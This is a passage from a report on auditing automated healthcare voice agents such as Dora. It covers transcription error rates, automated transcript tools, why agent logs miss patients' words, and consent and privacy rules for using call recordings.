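| Recogniser | British English accent | Other accents | Clinicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
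| Google | 30.0% | 32.2% | 28.5% | 33.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 30.2% | 32.7% | 26.7% | 35.8% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 31.6% | 37.2% | 32.8% | 35.2% |

All three recognisers transcribed patients less accurately than clinicians, although patients' words matter most in a symptom check. This may be partly because the actors playing patients used mobiles and the clinicians used laptops. Most participants were between 25 and 45, so the figures are a poor guide to errors with older patients, such as most people who have cataract surgery. The recognisers are also several years old, so a service should measure the errors of the one it uses.

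Patients with memory problems can be even harder to transcribe. In *Computational cognitive assessment*, Mirheidari, Blackburn and colleagues report a word error rate of 59% on 18 recordings of people talking to an early version of the Sheffield virtual doctor. Timing can still be informative when most of the words are wrong. In the same study, two measures of patients' pauses ranked second and third among the 22 most useful features for sorting people into diagnostic groups.

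### Adding the notation automatically

GailBot, the program that Umair and colleagues built, produces a first draft of a Jeffersonian transcript. It sends the recording to a speech recogniser, which returns each word with its start and end time. GailBot uses these times to calculate the silence between words, marks longer pauses and starts a new line when the speaker changes. Separate modules then mark overlap, laughter and unusually fast or slow speech.

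Umair and colleagues acknowledge that GailBot places overlap marks only approximately. It also can't detect points of possible completion, so it sometimes divides turns in the wrong place. Both faults matter for a question like Dora's, where an auditor needs to know whether the patient started to answer before or after the question sounded complete.

In their later article, Umair and colleagues compared GailBot's transcripts with those of human transcribers and other software. They concluded that GailBot substantially improves on existing programs but still has limitations, and they present its output as a draft for people to correct. In the invented call about chest pain and tablets, GailBot could have restored the 1.2 seconds of silence before "Not really". It had no module for breaths or intonation, so the draft would still have omitted the signs that the patient was about to continue.

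### Having language models label the talk

Language models can label long transcripts with little effort, but checking the labels takes time. Chen and colleagues had a model divide clinic visits into phases and spent 40 hours checking samples of its work. They spent 23 of those hours checking the phases in 29 of the 439 visits, or about 48 minutes per visit.

The model also extracted 11,696 questions from the visits. All but one of a sample of 100 were real questions, but the researchers didn't measure how many questions the model had missed. An auditor looking for questions that an agent failed to ask would need that figure, because the agent may have asked a question that the model missed.

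The reviewer checked the labels against the automatic transcript instead of the audio, so the result shows that the model labelled the transcript well, but not that the transcript was accurate. Transcription errors can affect the labels considerably. Liesenfeld and colleagues ran a simple labelling program on human and automatic transcripts of the same English conversations. For the eight most common types of action, the number of labels differed by an average of 28% to 47%, depending on the speech recogniser. The automatic transcripts led to too few labels for agreement and short acknowledgements, and too many for questions. For example, Whisper split off the fragment "in your house", which the program labelled as a yes/no question.

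### Why an agent's log can't audit the agent

An agent's log usually contains only the recogniser's version of what the patient said, so it would leave out the missed answer in Dora's cataract call. For *WER is Unaware*, Ellis and colleagues matched patients' real words to the recognisers' output and needed a category for utterances with no counterpart.

A log can also misrepresent turns. *Everything Counts* reports that most voice agents treat silence as the end of a turn. If a patient says "no", pauses and then adds "well, only at night", the agent may ask its next question during the pause. The log would then show two patient turns, and the second would look like an odd reply to the new question rather than the rest of an interrupted answer.

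Adding an AI judge doesn't solve the problem if the judge reads the same log. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis and colleagues gave their judges the same transcript as the agent. That was reasonable because they simulated the conversations in text, so there was no audio to miss. On a real call, neither the agent nor the judge would see the patient's missing answer, and the judge could pass the agent for responding sensibly to what was left.

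The same study recorded each agent's full intended turn and the part it delivered before being interrupted. Live services should do this too, because otherwise a log could record a full warning about a red and painful eye as delivered when the patient heard only the first few words.

### Dividing the work

Software can search thousands of calls for likely trouble, and people can then transcribe the passages that matter. In *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, for example, Peter Wallis searched transcripts of people booking travel through automated systems for swear words, then worked backwards to find what had gone wrong. He cites unpublished results from another project in which only 2% of calls had a recognisably annoyed caller. At that rate, a random sample of 200 calls would contain about four such calls.

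Patients may repeat themselves or give up without swearing, so a health service needs a wider search. It could divide the work like this.

1. Software compares the sound on the patient's channel with the agent's log, and flags places where the patient made a sound but the log contains no words.
2. It also flags overlaps, repeated answers and silences that are long for that agent.
3. A person listens to the flagged passages and to a random selection of calls with no flags.
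4. An analyst transcribes the passages that show trouble, working from the audio and starting before the trouble began.
5. A clinician compares those transcripts with the answers the agent stored.

The first step works around the missing answers without anyone transcribing a call. It will also pick up coughs and televisions, but a listener can quickly dismiss these. The service has to keep the audio, in which patients' voices are identifiable, because the first four steps can't be done from a log alone.

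Not every passage needs full notation. *Um, er* (2016) describes a less detailed style, "Jeffersonian lite", that some researchers use. An auditor could mark only pauses, overlaps and cut-off words at first, then add intonation and breaths where a finding depends on them. Wallis argues that analysts should do their own transcribing because it makes them listen closely to the recording.

Suppose the search of 200 calls leads to 60 one-minute passages worth transcribing. At the median rate of Simonotti's transcribers, transcribing them would take about 28 hours. Listening to 40 unflagged calls to check the search would add nearly seven, bringing the total to about 35 hours instead of 940. If none of those 40 calls contained any trouble, up to about 7% of all the unflagged calls could still contain some, so a service that needs more certainty should listen to more of them.

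## Consent, privacy and access to recordings

Auditors need the audio of a call because an agent's log leaves out some of what patients say. But a hospital or helpline can't simply hand over recordings of people talking about their health. How auditors get permission affects which calls they hear. Most of the evidence on consent comes from patients talking to human doctors, nurses and receptionists, with a little from trials of the automated caller Dora.

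### How recordings reach an auditor

Clinical trials usually ask for written consent first. Patients in the trials of the newer Dora agreed in writing that researchers could use anonymised recordings of their calls, including in academic publications. Hazel and colleagues report that patients also confirmed during the call that they were happy for their anonymised data to be used for research and training. If the agent itself asks for this spoken consent, an auditor should listen to that exchange too, because a patient who answers early, or says yes to get on with the call, may not have taken in what they agreed to.

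Selman, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *Communicating treatment options to older patients with advanced kidney disease*, also asked for consent twice when they recorded 110 consultations at four UK kidney units. Patients received information by post, gave consent to a researcher before entering the consulting room and confirmed it afterwards. The second request is useful because patients don't know in advance what they will say, and someone who agrees to be recorded discussing dialysis may end up talking about how they want to die.

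Sikveland and colleagues analysed receptionists' calls that the surgeries had already recorded for training. Existing recordings like these show ordinary calls in which nobody was thinking about a study, but callers often have little choice about being recorded. In its *Call Recording Policy*, Elizabeth Courtauld Surgery tells patients who want to opt out to come in and speak in person, which a housebound patient can hardly do. The surgery records calls to protect staff from abuse, find problems in its own processes and give clinicians a record. Finding problems would cover the surgery's own audit of an AI receptionist, but none of these purposes clearly covers giving the recordings to a university.

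Ethics committees sometimes approve a study without individual consent. Lifeline Australia couldn't ask for consent to use the 6,618 crisis chats that Mazzer studied, because the people seeking help were anonymous. Lifeline tells everyone who contacts the service that it may use their data for research. It removed any identifying details from the messages and kept the data in its own secure system, where the researchers worked on it.

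A company that runs an agent gets recordings through its contract with the health service. In the Dora trials, the researchers worked under data-sharing agreements between Ufonia, which developed Dora, and the healthcare providers. Patients rarely see such a contract, although it may determine whether the company can use their calls to improve its product.

### Health data in UK and EU law

A recording of a patient describing symptoms is health data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in both its EU and UK versions, forbids using health data unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, the provision or management of health care, and scientific research with safeguards. A hospital auditing its own calls would probably rely on the exception for managing care, and a university on the one for research, so data protection law may not require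 either to get consent. EU countries can add their own conditions for health data, so permission to study calls in one country may not be enough in another.

English law also has a duty of confidentiality, which protects what patients tell the people treating them. A hospital's own staff can usually check the quality of care without asking each patient, if patients know about this and haven't objected. An outside analyst generally needs consent or another legal ground.

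In England and Wales, regulations linked to section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allow the Health Research Authority to let researchers use confidential patient information without consent, after taking advice from the independent Confidentiality Advisory Group. The research must have a medical purpose and serve patients or the public. Applicants must also show that it isn't practicable to get consent or use anonymous data. An auditor could make a good case for using thousands of old calls, but a weaker one for future calls, because an automated agent can ask every patient for consent.

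Two recent laws make research easier in some respects. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, scientific research can be commercial, and people can consent to an area of research before anyone has planned the exact project. That should help both companies studying their own calls and universities building archives, but it doesn't remove the duty of confidentiality. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will let researchers apply to national bodies for many kinds of electronic health data, mostly from 2029. It is unclear whether these will include call recordings.

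### US privacy rules and the note-taking lawsuits

In the US, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) Privacy Rule covers most health providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. The rule lets a hospital study its own calls to improve quality without asking each patient, unless the main aim is to produce knowledge that applies more widely. A study with that aim counts as research, and the hospital generally needs each patient's authorisation or a review board's waiver to use identifiable recordings. An internal audit is therefore easier to arrange than one that other hospitals could learn from.

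The Privacy Rule doesn't apply to data that a hospital has properly de-identified. One method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". A voice print is a pattern computed from somebody's speech, so a recording isn't a voice print, but anyone with the recording can make one. The other method is to have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small, which would be difficult if the recording contained a patient's unaltered voice.

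Making the recording can also be illegal. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. Several recent lawsuits concern AI tools that record a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. Mental health providers also increasingly use these tools, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a San Diego man who learned from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his appointment, and who sued in November 2025. TechTarget reports that patients sued two more Californian health organisations on similar grounds in April 2026.

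The lawsuits have continued. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) covers a November case under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The same month, Van Alstin, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported a claim that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let a vendor take recordings and use them to improve its products. These are allegations, but patients are objecting both to the recording itself and to a company's later use of it. Asking permission to record wouldn't settle the second objection.

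Courts have reached different results on the use of AI in telephone calls. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed Californian privacy claims to proceed against the maker of an AI agent that takes pizza orders. *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (Duane Morris, 2025) explains that the judge asked whether the vendor could use the calls for its own purposes, rather than treating it as an extension of the restaurant. In January 2026 another federal court dismissed a claim about AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the complaint relied only on federal wiretap law, not on a state law like California's. A hospital using an automated caller in several states would be wise to follow the strictest rule.

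### Why a detailed transcript is hard to anonymise

Removing names from a transcript is much easier than disguising the other details that identify a speaker. A patient might tell an automated agent, "I were on the lifeboat thirty year, and I've not been out since me eye went." This invented sentence contains no name, date or place, but many people in a small fishing town in northern England would know who said it.

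A typist might tidy the grammar, which removes the dialect but leaves the story. An editor could replace the lifeboat, which makes the patient recognisable, with an office job, but readers might then no longer see why "Great, thank you" was such a poor reply from the agent.

Audio is harder still, and every way of disguising it removes something that an analyst might need.

| Change | What it hides | What the analyst loses |
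|---|---|---|
| Silence the names | Spoken names | Anything said at the same moment on the same channel |
| Raise or lower the pitch of the whole voice | The voice, from a casual listener | Natural voice quality, such as a tremble |
| Have software read the transcript in a new voice | The voice and most of the accent | The patient's own intonation, breaths, timing and crying |
| Share only the transcript | The voice | Any chance to check the transcript against the recording |

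None of these changes hides what the caller describes, so a neighbour may still recognise someone whose pitch has changed. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, suggests asking whether a motivated intruder with no special skills could identify the person. A short extract usually passes this test far more easily than a whole call. "Okay, apart from dry eyes" could come from thousands of patients, so researchers can print it and restrict the rest of the call to approved analysts.

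### Who refuses, and how refusal changes the sample

Consent rates seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *The ‘One in a Million’ study* (Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017), patients at 12 general practices in the west of England received a leaflet when they arrived and could discuss the study with a researcher. Of the 421 eligible patients, 334 (79%) agreed. For *The telesafe archive* (Edwards, Caddick and colleagues, 2026), researchers contacted patients remotely after a telephone consultation with a GP, and 123 of 2,053 (6%) consented. In Dora's 2024 evaluation, 225 of 767 invited patients (29%) took part.

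Many of those who didn't consent to the telephone study may have ignored the invitation rather than objected to it. The odds of consent at practices in the most deprived fifth of areas were also only 0.22 times those in the least deprived fifth. At those odds, if 10% of patients agreed in the least deprived areas, about 2.4% would agree in the most deprived. The study compared seven practices, so the true gap could be considerably smaller or larger. When Jepson and colleagues asked patients in person, the gap was only four percentage points (77.5% against 81.4%). The two studies differ in other ways, but an auditor who wants to include poorer patients should probably pay someone to ask for their consent in person.

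In a Dutch study of filmed GP consultations, *Are patients' preferences regarding the place of treatment heard and addressed*, 77.6% of patients agreed, and those who refused were on average five years older and more often men. Some people refuse for reasons other than the recording. In the hospital pilot with frail older people described in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Perceived Effectiveness of Video-Based Patient Records*, 22 of 51 declined. Eight didn't want to take part in research, and only two objected to the filming. In three other cases, relatives or others close to the patient refused because they thought the patient would dislike it.

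People may also be less willing to consent if they are asked after a bad call. In an invented example, 2,000 patients speak to an automated agent and 400 of the calls go wrong.

| Group of calls | Went wrong | Went well | Share that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Consenting, if 6% agree in both groups | 24 | 96 | 20% |
| Consenting, if 3.5% agree after a bad call and 7% after a good one | 14 | 112 | 11% |

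In the last row, the auditor would report barely half the true rate of trouble, however carefully they transcribed the 126 calls. Consent given before a call can't depend on how the call went. A service that asks again afterwards, as the kidney units did, should therefore record how many people withdraw and, as far as the rules allow, what happened in their calls.

Researchers need to know something about the people who refused in order to measure this bias. *Asking informed consent may lead to significant participation bias* measured it for health records at a Dutch hospital, with a waiver from the hospital's ethics committee. Of 5,730 patients invited, 1,907 refused and 1,445 never responded. Young patients, old patients and those with less education were more likely to refuse.

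Staff and organisations can refuse too. Only 40 of the 93 GPs approached for the Dutch film study took part, and 10 of the 12 practices in One in a Million trained new GPs, a far higher share than usual. A chatbot's maker can also refuse to have it recorded, and a company with a poor product has more reason to do so.

### People in crisis, children and people with dementia

Consent is least meaningful when someone urgently needs help. A suicidal person who has to accept a privacy policy before talking to anyone will probably accept whatever it says. If the service asks at the end, it misses people who hung up in distress. The historian Hannah Zeavin explained on a podcast by the DAIR Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, that early suicide lines were anonymous partly because attempted suicide was a crime in Britain and much of the US. Zeavin objects that collecting callers'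 data for automated systems removes that protection.

Researchers often leave children out, as Jepson and colleagues did. Asking a parent for permission is reasonable when the parent has brought the child to a doctor, but on a child protection line it could put the child in danger by revealing the call. It wouldn't have been safe to send a letter home to the girl who rang the NSPCC about abuse by her mother's boyfriend. A helpline may have to judge carefully whether the child understands enough to consent, or rely on approval to use the recording without consent.

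In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 allows some research with people who can't consent for themselves. Researchers need approval from an ethics committee and must consult someone close to the patient about what the patient would want. In the pilot with frail older people, someone close to the patient was involved in the decision for 12 of the 29 patients recruited, so requiring every patient's own consent could have excluded about two-fifths of the sample.

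Many studies nevertheless exclude these patients. *Does the delivery of diagnostic news affect the likelihood*, a conversation analysis of cancer consultations, left out people who had cognitive impairment or didn't speak fluent English. Jepson and colleagues also required fluent English and the capacity to consent. These exclusions protect patients from agreeing to something they don't understand. But patients who struggle to follow a consent form may also struggle to follow an automated caller, and an audit without them would overstate how well the caller works.

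### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers answer people in distress by text message. Its board allowed the founder to start a for-profit company, Loris.ai, and kept a significant share in it. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member boyd (2022) writes that Loris was meant to sell training based on what the charity had learned, and that it had controlled access to conversations from which the charity had removed identifying details.

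On 28 January 2022, Politico revealed ethical concerns about Crisis Text Line's data-sharing arrangement with Loris. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the charity announced the end of the data-sharing three days later. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the charity said it had asked Loris to delete the data and that Loris had not accessed it since the beginning of 2020. Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, later wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity had cut all ties with Loris in 2022 and had never gained financially from the relationship.

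The main objection, made by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, was that commercial use of crisis messages was unethical however well the charity had anonymised them. The charity had defended itself by quoting EPIC's earlier description of it as "a model steward of personal data". The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reports EPIC's reply that this praise followed a discussion of the charity's policies, not a technical review. Hospitals make the same mistake when they accept a supplier's account of its own anonymisation without testing it.

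The board knew that consent was weak. boyd writes that nobody in a crisis reads terms of service, but that it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train counsellors, because doing so helped the next person who texted. boyd voted in favour of Loris, hoping that wider training would reduce the need for a crisis line, and now regrets the vote.

Using transcripts to audit a crisis chatbot is closer to using them to train counsellors than to sharing them with Loris, because an audit can make the same service safer for the people who use it. It would be more like sharing them with Loris if the chatbot's maker kept the transcripts to develop products for other customers. A helpline can forbid this in the contract, and it should tell callers so in one short sentence. Crisis Text Line now sends texters a link to a policy that begins with a plain summary, and they can have their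 data deleted by texting DELETE.

### Archives, actors and simulated patients

Some researchers avoid seeking new consent by using recordings from patients who have already agreed to reuse. In the One in a Million archive, 300 patients let other researchers apply to use their consultations. Applicants need approval from an NHS ethics committee and a university data committee. The archive includes video, questionnaires and medical records, so an analyst can trace a remark from the consultation to a later visit. But it covers face-to-face visits from 2014 and 2015 and has no telephone calls.

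The telesafe archive fills part of that gap with 91 reusable recordings of GPs on the phone, most of them linked to health records. On average, the calls last just over seven minutes, about as long as a Dora call, and cover 1.77 problems. This makes them a useful comparison for an automated caller that asks about only one condition. Analysts could hear typing in 69% of the recordings, which gives patients a clue to why the GP is silent. An automated agent doesn't provide this clue. However, patients who responded to the invitation may have been unusually willing to take part or pleased with their GP.

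Neither archive contains calls with an automated agent. Developers often use actors for those. Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues staged their 57 consultations because collecting consent for real ones or de-identifying them is costly, especially with audio. Each actor studied a card listing symptoms, medical history and how to answer an open question. The recordings can be shared freely, and the true facts of each case are known. But an actor has no reason to play down a symptom out of embarrassment, and nobody's treatment depends on how the actor answers a confusing question.

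Patients simulated by AI are even cheaper and have no privacy to protect, but they present only the difficulties built into them, and text simulations also leave out the audio. Mock and simulated calls are good for finding faults before an agent speaks to patients, but they can't show how often those faults occur once it does.

### Independence from the developer

Hazel and colleagues' study of Dora had six authors, four of whom worked for Ufonia. The company's staff know when the voice, the prompts or the model changed, which an outsider might never discover, and the study might not have happened without their cooperation. But readers have to trust that the team didn't leave out calls with different patterns when it chose extracts. An outside analyst has to trust the developer in a similar way if the developer chooses which calls to send.

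In the UK and EU, a hospital usually decides how its patients' data are used, and the supplier acts on its instructions. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the supplier to cooperate with audits by the hospital or an auditor it appoints. These audits cover how the supplier handles the data, not how well its agent talks to patients. A hospital that also wants to check the conversations should add contract terms that give it access to the original audio, let it draw the sample itself and prevent the supplier from blocking publication.

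Auditors could also invite patients to send in recordings of their own calls, although people with a complaint would be more likely to respond. Under the GDPR, people can generally get a copy of their personal data, including any recording of their call that the service still has. Patients in the US may not have this option. The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports a 2026 ruling by a Washington state judge, who compared AI recordings from the exam room to a clinician's handwritten notes.

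### How much access an auditor should have

Keeping consultations confidential can hide problems in care, as the kidney-clinic recordings show. Clinicians mentioned both dialysis and treatment without dialysis 21 times, but 15 of those times they presented treatment without dialysis as a lesser option. Patients who heard it presented as a main option gave the discussion a median score of 37 out of 45 for shared decision-making, compared with 24 for the others (p = 0.041). The comparison covered only 15 consultations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The clinicians' own scores didn't differ significantly, so a health service that relied on what clinicians reported would have had no reason to look for the problem.

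Patients may say less if they think strangers will listen, and a leaked recording can't be taken back. In the discussion groups described in *Let's get the best quality research we can*, everyone would have let researchers review their medical records if asked, but opinion split evenly on whether researchers could do so without asking. The groups were discussing written records, and people might well be more protective of recordings of their voices.

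Most of the risk comes from copying whole recordings and using them for other purposes, and an audit doesn't need to do either. Approved analysts can work inside the service's own system, as Mazzer did at Lifeline, and publish counts with a few short extracts from patients who consented. This is a better compromise than excluding outsiders or releasing supposedly anonymous audio.

Even that may be too much access for crisis lines. A helpline could instead train its own supervisors, who already review conversations, to code a random sample of all calls. An outside analyst would check their coding of calls from people who had consented. Because the supervisors coded both groups, the helpline could also see whether calls went wrong more often among people who had not consented, and correct its figures if they did.
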